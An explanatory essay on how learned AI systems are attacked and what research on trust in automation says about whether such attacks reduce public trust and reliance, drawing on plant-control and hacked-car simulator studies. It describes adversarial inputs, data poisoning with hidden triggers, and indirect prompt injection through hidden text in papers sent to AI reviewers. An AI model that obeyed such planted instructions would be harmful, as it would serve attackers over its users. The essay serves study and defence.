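# Does hacking AI systems erode public trust, and what else does trust in AI depend on?

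## How learned systems are attacked, and what trust and reliance mean

Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attempts to make AI systems fail, leak information or serve someone other than their owner. It deals with learned systems, which are software whose behaviour comes from training on data, such as image classifiers, spam filters and chatbots. Training adjusts the numbers inside a model, called parameters, until its outputs fit a large collection of examples. An image classifier can therefore learn to tell a castle from a monastery without anyone writing out the rules. The trained model usually works on inputs that resemble its examples, but it can fail badly on inputs designed to exploit gaps in what it learned. Work on attacks against learned systems began in the 1990s with tampered training sets and grew in the 2000s, when people tried to get messages past learned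 email filters.

Research on trust in machines began outside computer security, with psychologists and engineers who have asked since the 1980s why one operator leaves an automatic controller running and another switches it off. Security writers use the same word when they warn that attacks on learned systems will erode public trust in AI, but security researchers have seldom tested that prediction on people. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, searched a curated list of 9,275 papers on adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model) and judged that nine engaged seriously with the human side. Four of the nine concerned trust in the system. Automatic filters did most of the sorting and may have missed some papers, and trust studies in psychology journals would rarely appear on such a list, but the share is still very small.

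### Four kinds of attack

An attack is a deliberate act, by an outsider or an insider, to make a system fail, leak or serve the attacker. A malfunction is a failure that nobody intended. *AI Security*, an extract from Siva Kumar and Anderson's 2023 book, gives an example of a malfunction. The US Air Force trained an experimental system to detect surface-to-surface missiles. It reached about 90 percent accuracy, but only about 25 percent in field tests, because it had learned to detect missiles at an oblique angle and the tests included vertical ones. Someone who saw only the misses could not have ruled out sabotage, which complicates the question of whom people blame when a system fails.

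Altered inputs are the best-known form of attack. *Hacking AI* (Lohn, 2020), a primer for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives the example of a photograph of Healy Hall, a building on the Georgetown campus. A common image classifier labelled it a castle with 85.8 percent confidence. After a program changed many pixels by tiny amounts, the same classifier labelled it a triceratops with 99.9 percent confidence, though the two pictures look identical to a person. A few smudge-like stickers on a physical stop sign can also make a classifier label it a 45 mph speed limit sign. In both cases, the attacker leaves the model's parameters unchanged and finds an input that the model already gets wrong.

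Corrupting a model's training data, which security researchers call poisoning, changes the model itself. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that kept learning from the messages people sent it. Pranksters organised to flood it with racist messages, and within hours Tay was producing its own. Microsoft took it down within 16 hours of launch. According to Siva Kumar and Anderson, the company had prepared for individual troublemakers but not for a coordinated crowd. Lohn describes a possible attack that would be harder to notice, in which a few doctored examples teach a model a special response to one trigger, and nothing looks wrong until the trigger appears.

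When a chatbot summarises a document, its language model processes the operator's instructions and the document as one stream of text, so it can follow instructions hidden in the document. Some people have planted hidden text of this kind to sway AI systems that review scientific papers, and *When AI reviews science* (2026) cites these incidents as a reason to keep human reviewers and audit trails in the process. Job applicants used to do something similar by adding keywords to their CVs in white type, which screening software could count but human readers could not see. Hiding instructions in outside material is known as "indirect prompt injection", which the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) lists with data poisoning among the risks that set AI apart from other software.

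Ordinary intrusion requires no knowledge of machine learning. In his 2020 essay *Attacking Machine Learning Systems*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier points out that someone who broke into a sign-reading system could swap the labels for "stop" and "45 mi/h". The software would keep matching images to labels without detecting the switch. Schneier expected most attacks on learned systems to work this way, just as most people who steal encrypted messages attack the computer that runs the encryption rather than the mathematics.

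Lohn distinguishes between attacks that cause mistakes, attacks that extract secrets, and attacks that slow or stop the system. Suppose an attacker queries a medical diagnosis service and works out from the confidence of its answers that a particular patient's records were in the training data. The attack harms the patient without causing a wrong diagnosis, so users may have good reason to distrust the company even though its product works as well as before.

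Researchers disagree about how often these attacks happen. Siva Kumar and Anderson write that attempts against even the most robust learned systems succeed about half the time. They compare this with the standard the computer scientist David Evans gives for operating systems, which is a success rate under one in 400 million attempts. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, consider how often anyone attempts an attack, and conclude that for most companies the specialised attacks are improbable or have cheaper remedies than a hardened model.

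Hardening also usually makes a model less accurate on honest inputs, which users would notice. Raff and colleagues calculate how much accuracy a firm can give up before hardening causes more errors than it prevents. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, every attack on the hardened one fails, and all errors are equally bad. The limit is then the ordinary model's accuracy multiplied by the share of inputs that are attacks. If the ordinary model is 95 percent accurate and 1 percent of inputs are attacks, the limit is 0.95 × 0.01, or just under one percentage point. A hardened model that scores below 94.05 percent therefore makes more mistakes overall than the vulnerable one. Both of these works date from 2023, before chatbots with access to email, files and websites were common, and the odds for hidden instructions could be quite different now.

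### The claim that attacks erode trust

Fan and colleagues argue that even small drops in performance caused by an attacker "will quickly erode" users' trust, and that after a few conspicuous errors users hesitate to use the system again. They base this on research into how people react to an AI system's visible performance. They also argue that the attack can no longer influence users' decisions once users stop relying on the system. Security writers seldom mention this consequence, which implies that losing trust partly protects users.

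Other sources mention in passing that attacks can erode trust. *Quantum-Enhanced Adversarial Robustness in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that vulnerability to manipulation "can undermine user trust". The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, warns in *Navigating the Liminal Edge of AI Security* that poisoning threatens "not only functionality but also trust", and the psychologist Phil Morgan has issued a similar warning about hacked cars.

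The 2021 final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which the US Congress had set up to study AI and national defence, makes an official version of the claim. According to NSCAI's *Chapter 7*, if AI systems routinely fail to work as designed, leaders and operators will turn away from them, Congress will withhold the money and "the American people will not support them". That sentence covers every sort of failure, and the chapter mentions vulnerability to attack only later, as one of several weaknesses. It also groups together four sets of people who know very different things, since operators see the failures first-hand while most citizens see a headline at best. The UK government (2025) puts the argument positively, presenting security as something the country needs to build trust and let organisations adopt AI with confidence.

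Two works in which readers might expect to find the claim that attacks erode public trust are more cautious or raise a different concern. Lohn writes about errors, leaks and physical harm, and mentions the public's goodwill when warning that if the United States attacks other countries' learned systems, it should take care not to alienate developers or "the public at large who rely on machine learning". The opening chapter of Siva Kumar and Anderson's 2023 book, *Not with a Bug, But with a Sticker*, has a section headed "In AI, We Overtrust". Nate Fick, a former head of the security company Endgame, wrote in an endorsement of the book, "We over-trust artificial intelligence at our peril". Experiments in which people followed a faulty robot give that concern some support. But it is in tension with the prediction that attacks will erode trust, because if people trust AI too much, an attack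 that lowered their trust might benefit them.

### Five links between an attack and lower reliance

For an attack to make the public rely less on AI, five things have to happen in turn:

1. Success: the attack works.
2. Discovery: people learn of it.
3. Blame: they hold the system or its maker responsible, and not only the attacker.
4. Spillover: they extend the blame from that system to AI in general.
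5. Withdrawal: they rely on AI less.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five links holds 70% of the time when the earlier ones have held. All five would then hold about 17% of the time, so a writer could judge each link correctly and still overestimate how often the whole chain holds.

The chain is a simplification. People can discover a weakness without a harmful attack, as in 2019, when the Chinese company Tencent published a video of its own researchers making a Tesla swerve with a small sticker on the road. People can also stop using the product that failed without changing their view of AI, in which case hacking would have eroded trust in one company but not in AI in general.

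Many attacks probably go unnoticed. A person looking at the altered picture of Healy Hall would see nothing wrong, and only the classifier's odd label would reveal the attack. A competent thief of training data also wants the theft to go unnoticed. If no one learns of an attack, people have no reason to change how much they trust the system, however much damage the attack does.

Fan, Zhang and Yuan, who predicted quick erosion, show in *When AI Persuades* (2026) how this can happen even when the error is visible. They gave 205 people 40 questions each, with an AI system's answer and an explanation for it. Ten answers were right. The other thirty were wrong and came with explanations that a language model had written to be convincing. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and said what they based the rating on. In about 65 percent of cases they based it on the explanation, and in those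 cases trust averaged 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. When they relied on their own knowledge, they trusted wrong answers less, with an average of 4.47 compared with 5.76 for right ones.

In the same experiment, trust fell when participants caught several misleading explanations in a row, and it recovered after a run of sound ones. Their general trust in AI was about the same at the end as at the start, although a minority finished with less. Losing trust in this system therefore had little effect on trust in AI generally, at least in a session of about 45 minutes with nothing at stake. The experiment cannot separate the effects of attacks from those of malfunctions, because participants had no obvious way to tell a planted explanation from a fluent explanation of an accidental error.

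### Trust, reliance and calibration

Whether trust has fallen depends on what the word means, and researchers have used it for an expectation, a willingness and an action. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See that much of the later research builds on, defines it as the "attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. The agent can be a machine or another person. In a 1995 work on trust within organisations, Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman defined it as the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another ...". This willingness comes from expecting the other party to do something important, whether or not the first party can monitor or control them. Both definitions require that the person has something to lose. Many surveys and experiments ask for a rating when nothing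 is at risk, so they measure stated trust, which is how much people say they trust a system.

Reliance is the act of using a system, leaving it in control or accepting its output. Lee and See place trust and reliance in a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude, and it does not always lead to reliance. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to engage it, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also affect reliance. People can also rely on systems they distrust, as when an employee has to use new software all day because the firm has abolished the old procedure. A poll that finds falling trust therefore does not show whether anyone has changed their behaviour.

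Trustworthiness consists of the properties of a system and its operator that would justify trusting them, whether or not anyone does. Jane Pinelis, who ran AI assurance at the US Department of Defense when Siva Kumar and Anderson were writing, prefers the phrase "justified confidence" because she thinks confidence, unlike trust, can be measured. One can estimate the odds that a system will withstand an attack, much as a forecaster estimates the odds of rain.

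Calibrated trust is trust that matches how well a system performs in a given situation. *The More You Know* (Kraus et al., 2019) credits the idea to Bonnie Muir's 1987 work and treats it as the ideal result of a person's dealings with a machine. Overtrust is trust greater than the system deserves. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew trusted a malfunctioning navigation system and let the ship drift off course for about a day or more, until it ran aground. Disuse is refusing or abandoning a system that would have done the task better, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit.

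Two more terms from the review help describe how attacks affect trust. Resolution is how finely a person's trust tracks differences in a system's capability. When resolution is poor, a large drop in capability causes only a small drop in trust. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. If a driver whose trust is highly specific learns that stickers can fool a car's sign reader, they would trust the sign reader less, perhaps only in places where someone might tamper with signs, but would trust the parking sensors as much as before. Low specificity leads to spillover, in which the driver would trust the parking sensors less too.

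A fall in trust can therefore be warranted, although the word "erode" suggests damage. If the driver had believed that the sign reader could not fail, learning about the stickers makes their trust more accurate. If the same driver then stops using an emergency brake that works well and shares no weakness with the sign reader, their trust has fallen too far. To tell these cases apart, one needs to know how reliable the system is and against which threats, as well as how trust changed after the attack.

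### What people base trust on

Lee and See name three kinds of information on which a person can base trust in automation. These roughly match the three qualities that Mayer and his colleagues thought people look for in one another.

| Basis of trust in automation | What a person considers | Counterpart in trust between people |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | What the system does, and how reliably | Ability: skill in the matter at hand |
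| Process | How the system works, and whether the method suits the task | Integrity: keeping to principles the other person accepts |
| Purpose | Why its makers built it, and whether that fits the present use | Benevolence: wishing the other person well, apart from any profit |

Attacks can give people reason to doubt a system's performance, its process, or the motives of the company behind it. A misread stop sign is evidence about performance. Hidden instructions are more informative about process, because they show that the software does not reliably separate its operator's orders from the text it is working on. If a company learns of an intrusion and keeps quiet, customers may question its motives, and that doubt could outlast the technical repair.

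Under the scheme, it is unclear whether people should lose more trust in a maker after an attack than after a malfunction of the same size. They might lose less because an outsider's sabotage gives little reason to doubt the maker's intentions, although a successful attack also shows that someone can cause the failure again at will, which could reduce trust further.

### Whether anyone can trust a machine

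The philosopher Annette Baier's 1986 essay *Trust and Antitrust* distinguishes trust from other kinds of reliance, a distinction that some of this vocabulary seems to blur. Immanuel Kant's neighbours, for example, relied on his daily walk to tell the time. Baier writes that if he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. In her account, trusting someone means depending on their good will towards you, so they can betray you as well as disappoint you.

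On Baier's account, people can rely on a classifier but can't trust it, because it has no good will. They can trust only the people who built or run it. The ethicist Mark Ryan made a similar argument in *In AI We Trust* (2020), and warned that talk of trustworthy AI draws attention away from the people who should answer for it. Schneier raises a related concern in *AI and Trust* (2025). He distinguishes interpersonal trust from social trust, which concerns reliability and predictability across a society. He argues that people regularly confuse the two, and that AI will make the confusion worse, to the advantage of the corporations that control it. For example, a chatbot that talks like a friend encourages people to trust the company behind it as they would trust a friend, even though the company has earned social trust at most.

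One reply is conceptual. C. Thi Nguyen argues in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* (2022) that to trust something is to stop questioning it, and that a climber can trust a rope in this way. The other reply is empirical. Lee and See cite experiments in which people responded to computers much as they respond to other people. Users with a dominant manner tended to prefer software that said "You should definitely do this", while more submissive users preferred software that said "Perhaps you should do this". If people bring social attitudes to machines anyway, psychologists have good reason to measure those attitudes.

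The two camps are partly answering different questions. Lee and See ask what state a person is in and what the person will do next, so in their sense a machine can be trusted just as a colleague can. Baier asks what the trusted party owes, and only the people responsible for an AI system can owe anything on its behalf. The difference matters when people assign blame after an attack. They may lower their opinion of the product, or they may feel that its maker has betrayed them. Answers to the survey question "How far do you trust this system?" don't distinguish between these reactions.

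### Where official lists place security

Governments have mostly worked on trustworthiness, which they can specify. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations, in January 2023. It lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI: valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; privacy-enhanced; and fair, with harmful bias managed. Resistance to attack is part of one of the seven, although a leak would also count against privacy. According to the framework, the characteristics can conflict. For example, Raff and his colleagues expect a firm that hardens its model to lose accuracy, which would make the model more secure but less reliable. NIST (2025) has also published a taxonomy that sorts attacks by the stage of the system's life and by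 the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

The European Union's AI Act is legally binding, unlike the voluntary American framework. Its Article 15 requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score credit, to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The cybersecurity requirement covers data poisoning, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and these duties were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to December 2027 at the latest for most of these systems, and to August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety law already covers.

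A system can meet every item on such a list without gaining anyone's trust. Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt objected in 2023 that the EU's approach conflates trustworthiness with the acceptability of risk, because officials and experts decide which risks are tolerable and then describe whatever passes as worthy of trust. The public may disagree with those decisions or may never have heard of the test. In the experiment with misleading explanations, people relied mostly on how convincing the on-screen text was, and they could not have used a certificate of conformity to tell which answers were wrong.

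*The Trust Calibration Maturity Model* (2025) proposes closing the gap by grading systems in a form that users can see. At level 2 for safety and security, the developer has taken some security measures, but their details may be unknown. Level 3 requires strong guardrails, security measures from trusted parties, confidential handling of what users type, and known sources of training data. Under the model, there should also be assurance that the assessment is trustworthy. This is sensible, but it means that a user who doubts the company has to decide whether to believe the assessor.

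## When plant operators left a machine in control

To test whether losing trust in a machine makes people stop using it, psychologists can give them one they are free to switch off. Bonnie Muir, John Lee and Neville Moray did this in the late 1980s and early 1990s with a computer simulation of a pasteurisation plant. Operators could hand the work to automatic controllers or take it back at any moment, so the researchers could record when they relied on the controllers and compare that with how much they said they trusted them.

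### The plant and its faults

The operators had to heat juice or milk enough to pasteurise it without burning it. Liquid that stayed too cool went round again, which cut output. The conditions depended on a pump for the raw liquid, a pump for the steam that heated it, and a heater. Operators could leave these on automatic or type in the settings themselves. In a later version of the plant, described in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation* (Gao and Lee, 2006), realistic time lags meant that running it by hand took some skill.

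In Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment, each operator completed 60 trials over three days, including ten for training. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) reports that the researchers introduced pump faults on trials 26 and 40. A faulty pump ran faster or slower than its setting. After every trial, the operators rated their trust from 1 to 10, and the researchers logged the plant's output and the operators' use of automatic control. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) lists 18 operators for this experiment and six for Muir and Moray's 1996 work.

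Groups this small can show how one person's trust changes from trial to trial, but they are weak evidence of how the public would react. The operators had also practised on the plant and saw the effects of each fault for themselves, whereas most people would learn of an attack from the news.

Muir and Moray found that any sign of incompetence in the automation lowered trust, even when it did not affect the plant's overall performance. Distrust in one function of a pump spread to another function of the same pump, but not to independent equipment elsewhere in the plant. This is early evidence against distrust spreading widely, although the study had only a handful of participants, and they could see the other equipment working normally.

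### How far trust falls after a fault

Lee and Moray fitted an equation that predicts an operator's trust on each trial. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, who adapted it for fighter pilots, give the fitted version:

T(t) = 0.570 T(t−1) − 0.740 F(t) + (0.740 × 0.400) F(t−1) + 0.062 P(t) − (0.062 × 0.210) P(t−1)

- T(t) is the trust rating on trial t, from 1 to 10, and T(t−1) is the rating on the trial before.
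- F(t) is the size of the fault on trial t. It is 0 for no fault, and 1, 2, 3 or 4 when the device strays from its setting by an average of 15, 20, 30 or 35 percent. F(t−1) is the fault on the trial before.
- P(t) is the performance of the operator and the plant together, from 0 to 100 percent of the best possible, and P(t−1) is the same for the trial before.

The full model also has a random term for everything else that moves trust.

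The first coefficient means that 57 percent of the last trial's trust carries over to the next. T(t−1) already reflects most of the trust lost on the last trial. The previous fault has a plus sign because its term adds part of that trust back once the fault has passed.

Suppose performance holds steady at 80 percent. Without faults, trust settles at about 9.1. One fault of the largest size lowers trust by 0.740 × 4 = 2.96 points, to about 6.2. On the next trial the pump works properly again. Of this drop, 57 percent (1.69 points) carries over, but the previous-fault term restores 0.740 × 0.400 × 4 = 1.18 points, so trust is only 0.50 points below where it started. The gap then shrinks to 57 percent of its previous size on every trial. Three trials after the fault, it is 0.16 points, or about 6 percent of the original drop.

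| Trial | Trust if the pump recovers after one trial | Trust if the fault continues |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| First trial with the fault | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| One trial later | 8.6 | 5.6 |
| Two trials later | 8.8 | 5.4 |
| Three trials later | 8.9 | 5.2 |
| In the long run | 9.1 | 5.0 |

If the fault also cuts performance by 20 points for that one trial, trust falls by 4.2 points instead, and about 7 percent of that drop remains three trials later.

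The equation probably overstates how fully trust recovers. In it, trust always returns to its old level once performance recovers, but Gao and Lee report that trust in the 1992 experiment did not fully recover when the faulty pump improved. The equation goes back only one trial, which does seem to match the data. Moray told Raeth and Reising that adding earlier trials did not improve the fit.

Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, object that the model does not explain why the influences on trust should be added together. They also point out that it works only where someone can measure faults and performance on every trial. This limit matters for attacks because the equation has no term for whether the operator notices a fault. An operator can tell from the plant's output that a pump is running 35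 percent slow, but may not be able to tell from a classifier's output that it has been poisoned. Engineers still build on the equation, as in *Biomimetic Approach to Designing Trust-Based Robot-to-Human Object Handover* (December 2025).

### Trust minus self-confidence

Operators who trust a controller less still have to decide whether to do the job by hand, and they may not be good at it. So John Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, asked operators to rate both their trust in the automatic controllers and their confidence in their own manual control. He found that the two ratings together tracked whether operators chose automatic or manual control. An equation that combined the ratings with each operator's individual bias accounted for between 60.9 and 86.5 percent of the variance in use of the three automatic controllers. A further experiment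 with different faults gave the same result. Lee and Moray published the work under the same title in 1994.

Those percentages overstate how much trust and self-confidence explain by themselves, because individual biases also explain part of the result and so, as Gao and Lee describe the model, does the operator's previous use of the automation. Operators who had a controller on in one trial tend to have it on in the next, whatever the reason.

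The operator in the example above can lose trust in the controller and still leave it on. Her trust drops from 9.1 to 6.2 after the fault. If she rates her own manual skill at 5, her trust still exceeds her self-confidence by 1.2 points, down from 4.1, so she leaves the controller on. A colleague who sees the same fault and loses the same amount of trust, but rates his own skill at 8, is likely to take over, because his trust falls from 1.1 points above his self-confidence to 1.8 points below it.

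Gao and Lee put numbers on this choice. They tuned a computer simulation to data from 24 people who had run the juice plant, and found that the simulated operators' behaviour followed an S-shaped curve:

chance of using automatic control = 100 / (1 + e^(−5.13(x + 0.09)))

Here x is trust minus self-confidence, both on a scale from about 0 to 1. Dividing the example's ratings by ten roughly converts them to this scale. The first operator's chance of using automatic control then falls from 93 to about 75 percent, and her colleague's from 74 to about 39 percent.

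The 24 real participants usually spent a whole trial in either automatic or manual control. To reproduce this, Gao and Lee had their simulated operators change modes only when their preference for the other mode exceeded a threshold of 0.27. Under that rule, the operator with a self-confidence of 5 would keep the controller on until her trust fell below 2.3 out of 10. After switching it off, she would leave it off until her trust rose above 7.7.

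An attack can therefore greatly lower trust in a machine without lowering its use, because people compare it with whatever they would use instead. A traveller who doesn't speak the language may trust a translation app much less after reading that hackers have tampered with it, but still use it to order dinner. He might then check the bill more carefully. In the last of Lee's four experiments, operators looked more often at automation they distrusted, and Patton finds the same tendency across three eye-tracking studies, with an average correlation of −0.31 between trust and monitoring. People who can't do without a system may respond to losing trust in it mainly by checking it more closely.

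In the conference paper *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, Lee and Moray (1992) report that operators did switch to manual control when faults made automatic control impossible. An attack that visibly disables a system would probably have the same effect. Raeth and Reising also cite 1994 experiments by Victor Riley, which suggested that people rely less on automation when it has already proved unreliable and errors could have severe consequences. In one of those experiments, danger made no difference to trust until the second failure.

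In the conference paper, very few operators turned the automation on when disturbances hit manual control instead. The others kept going by hand even when this led to catastrophic failure. Switching on the automation took no more keystrokes than a manual command, so effort does not explain this. Lee and Moray suggest that operators were biased towards persisting with manual control. However, Gao and Lee had to give their simulated operators a bias towards automatic control to match the later data, in which every trial began with the automation on. People may simply tend to stay in the mode they are already in.

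Gao and Lee add a second reason why people might not start using a machine again. An operator can judge an automatic pump only while it is running, so someone who has switched it off never sees that it has recovered. A controller who ignores a radar display's advice, by contrast, can still see whether the advice was right. Drivers who turned off a hacked steering system would, like the pump operator, not see it working again, so they would have no reason to trust it more even if the maker had repaired the fault completely.

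### Why trust and use correlate so weakly

In Patton's review of studies that measured both trust and use, the average correlation between the two was about 0.15, so trust accounts for around 2 percent of the differences in use. Individual correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71. In Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment, all three were slightly negative.

That can be consistent with an equation that accounts for 60 percent or more of the variance, because the two figures measure different things. Patton's correlations compare one person with another at a given level of trust, and someone who trusts machines may also be very sure of their own skill. Lee followed the same people from trial to trial and took their self-confidence into account.

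Patton's experiments support the second approach. In both a simulated warehouse and a task that involved detecting hostile ships, participants used the automation more when their trust was high and their self-confidence was low. The ship task had four levels of difficulty, and use differed only between the easiest and the hardest. A follow-up found that how hard the work felt to people also mattered.

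*The dynamics of trust*, which reports two other process-control experiments, found that the link between trust and delegation took the same form, but was weaker, when people could hand tasks to a human partner instead of a machine.

In a 1997 review, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley distinguished the use of automation from three ways it can go wrong. Use is the operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, for example by failing to check it. Disuse is relying on it too little, as the paper-mill operators did when they rejected useful controllers. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a task without due regard for how that affects the people who have to work with it.

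Researchers usually tie misuse to too much trust and disuse to too little, as in *Automation Inner Speech as an Anthropomorphic Feature Affecting Human Trust*. The plant experiments suggest that operators' confidence in their own skill also matters. An operator who overrates his own skill may reject a controller that he trusts fairly well, and an operator with no manual skill may rely on one that she hardly trusts. Correcting their opinion of the machine might not change what either of them does.

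### Predictability, dependability and faith

Muir also had a theory that trust grows in three stages, which she took from work by John Rempel and colleagues (1985) on trust between people. The first stage is predictability, when a person sees that the machine behaves consistently. The second is dependability, a judgement, based on a longer record, that the machine can be relied on. The third is faith, the belief that the machine will also cope with situations the person has never seen it face.

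To test the theory, researchers ask operators to rate all three qualities and their overall trust, then check which rating best predicts overall trust at each stage. *Revisiting Trust in Machines* notes that Muir and Moray found the opposite order to the one in the theory. Faith mattered most at the start, then dependability, and predictability only at the end. This is plausible, since a newcomer has no record to judge the machine by and can only take it on faith, but the finding came from very few operators.

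This finding has not held up well. Long, Lee and colleagues (2022) write in *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?* that their own recent work failed to reproduce it. Jieun Lee (2020) rebuilt the milk plant for *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, a thesis at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, and ran it with 12 male students. Lee's later experiments used a simulator of a partly automated car and then the plant again, this time with engineering students. In both settings, dependability was generally the best predictor of trust from the first encounter onwards.

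The Tsukuba experiments also varied how the systems failed. Whether a failure occurred, and of what type, had a relatively small effect on trust in the plant. People seemed to care more about whether a failure put them at serious risk than about its type, and error-free running afterwards restored their trust. These results can't settle whether people would treat a hacked system like any other broken one, because participants had nobody to blame for the failures and no reason to fear that someone would cause another on purpose.

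Predictability makes errors easier to work around, even if it is not the best predictor of trust. A plant operator can learn to allow for a pump that always runs 15 percent slow, but a user can't make the same correction for a chatbot that gets a question right in one wording and wrong in the next. Erratic errors may also make an attack somewhat harder to notice, because one more strange answer doesn't look like tampering.

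### Trust from one moment to the next

Researchers can learn little from two faults in 60 trials about how people respond to a system that is often wrong. Yang and colleagues had 75 people try to recognise pictures they had seen earlier. On each of 40 trials, participants chose between two pictures, saw which one an automated aid recommended, made a final choice and learned whether that choice was right. They then rated their trust in the aid on a sliding scale, which the researchers scored from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70, 80 or 90 percent of the time, depending on the group.

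Failures lowered trust by more than successes raised it. The size of the change also depended on factors unrelated to the quality of the aid's advice. A wrong recommendation lowered trust more when the participant's final answer was also wrong, and a right one raised trust more when the participant had first chosen the wrong picture. There was weaker evidence that a wrong recommendation lowered trust more when the participant's first choice had been right. If the same holds for attacks, an attack that a user catches in time may lower trust much less than one that does harm, even if both expose the same flaw.

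Yang and other researchers used results like these to build a model that predicts trust more accurately than earlier ones. It treats trust at each moment as a Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. Expected trust is α / (α + β). Successes increase α and failures increase β, and a failure can count for more than a success.

Expected trust starts at 0.80 for both a new user with α = 8 and β = 2 and a long-standing user with α = 80 and β = 20. If a failure adds 2 to β, the new user's trust falls to 8/12, or 0.67, while the long-standing user's falls only to 80/102, or 0.78. In Lee and Moray's equation, by contrast, a fault of a given size lowers trust by the same 2.96 points on the fifth trial as on the fiftieth.

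If the newer model is right, an attack on a product that people have just started using would reduce trust far more than the same attack on one they have used for years. But this extrapolates from short experiments. Participants who came to the laboratory finished the 40 recognition trials in about nine minutes on average, and had at most a $5 bonus at stake.

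## Passengers and drivers in simulated hacked cars

No attacker caused the pump failures in the pasteurisation plant, but since 2022 several teams have run comparable experiments in driving simulators in which someone appears to hack the car. People in these experiments trusted the car less after some attacks. UNSW's *One cyberattack could kill trust in autonomous vehicles* (2025), an article from the University of New South Wales in Australia, makes the stronger claim that most people tested would never get into a self-driving car again if one were hacked today. But in a simulator study that let drivers take control whenever they liked, most of them let the car keep driving with a ransom demand on its screen.

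### A robotaxi that changes route or demands a ransom

Alam, Sabaliauskaite and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centric Impacts of Cyberattacks on Autonomous Vehicle User Interactions*, put 50 people in the front passenger seat of a simulated robotaxi in Coventry, England. Each person took three rides of 10 to 12 minutes on the same five-mile route, in an order that varied between people. One ride was normal. On another, the car changed route without authorisation, and the passengers got no sign that this was an attack. On the third, the tablet showing the trip's progress froze, and a demand for payment to resume the ride appeared. The passengers filled in a questionnaire after each ride.

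| Average rating, from 1 to 5 | Normal ride | Route change | Ransomware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 3.42 | 2.79 | 2.62 |
| Perceived safety | 3.78 | 2.64 | 2.29 |
| Confidence in privacy | 3.52 | 2.88 | 2.34 |
| Perceived risk | 2.57 | 3.50 | 3.71 |
| Intention to use the service | 2.98 | 2.21 | 1.92 |

Trust was 0.63 points lower after the route change than after the normal ride, and 0.80 points lower after the ransomware. Both differences were statistically significant, and both took average trust from a little above the middle of the scale to a little below it. Intention to use the service was only 2.98 after the normal ride, and it fell more than trust did, to 1.92.

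The order of the rides varied, which may hide part of the effect. If the researchers used every order equally, about two thirds of the passengers took the normal ride after at least one attack. Any leftover distrust would have lowered their rating of the normal ride too, so the true loss of trust would be larger than the table shows.

Trust did not differ significantly between the route change and the ransomware attack. Alam and colleagues infer that once something has violated trust even slightly, a more severe incident does little more damage in the short term. The data are compatible with this explanation but can't establish it. The paper gives two different values for the main test statistic on trust (31.74 in the text and 60.53 in a table), so the averages are a safer guide. Calculations from the averages and either value suggest that the extra loss of trust from the ransomware could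 plausibly be anything from zero to almost 0.4 points. The top of that range is more than half the loss from the route change. Passengers were also significantly less willing to use the service after the ransomware than after the route change.

Passengers could have taken the route change for a software bug or a road closure, yet it lowered trust by almost four fifths as much as an open ransom demand did. Most of the loss therefore didn't depend on people knowing that anyone had attacked the car. Their confidence in privacy also fell by 0.64 points, though a detour is little evidence of how a company protects data. Perhaps some passengers suspected that a stranger was controlling or tracking the car. Others may have been annoyed and rated the ride lower on everything.

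### A car that runs red lights

*Body Posture Analysis as an Objective Measurement for Human Trust Dynamics* (Lim, Xu and Rajivan, 2024) describes an American experiment in which an attack made the car drive dangerously, which neither of those robotaxi attacks did. Forty people sat through a normal city drive, one with an attack and another normal one, always in that order. Each drive lasted about ten minutes. During the attack, the car failed to recognise a stop sign, ran a red light and missed a pedestrian crossing, as if someone had compromised the software that interprets its surroundings. Afterwards, participants received a notice that there had been a cyberattack.

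In a 2025 *Human Factors* article on what appears to be the same experiment, Lim and other colleagues reported that trust fell after the attack and was still low after the faultless drive that followed. One group also received an update saying the weakness had been mitigated, but this did not significantly repair their trust. Marcinkiewicz, Zhang and colleagues, in *Trust and blame in autonomous vehicles*, describe the outcome as "only partial recovery", so trust presumably rose a little.

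Trust recovered more slowly in the simulated cars than in the juice plant, where, according to the fitted equation, most of the lost trust returns after one good trial. One likely reason is that running a red light can kill someone, while a slow pump only spoils a batch. Another is that if a hacker caused the bad drive, a good drive is weak evidence of safety, because the hacker could come back. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because every participant saw dangerous driving and heard that it was an attack.

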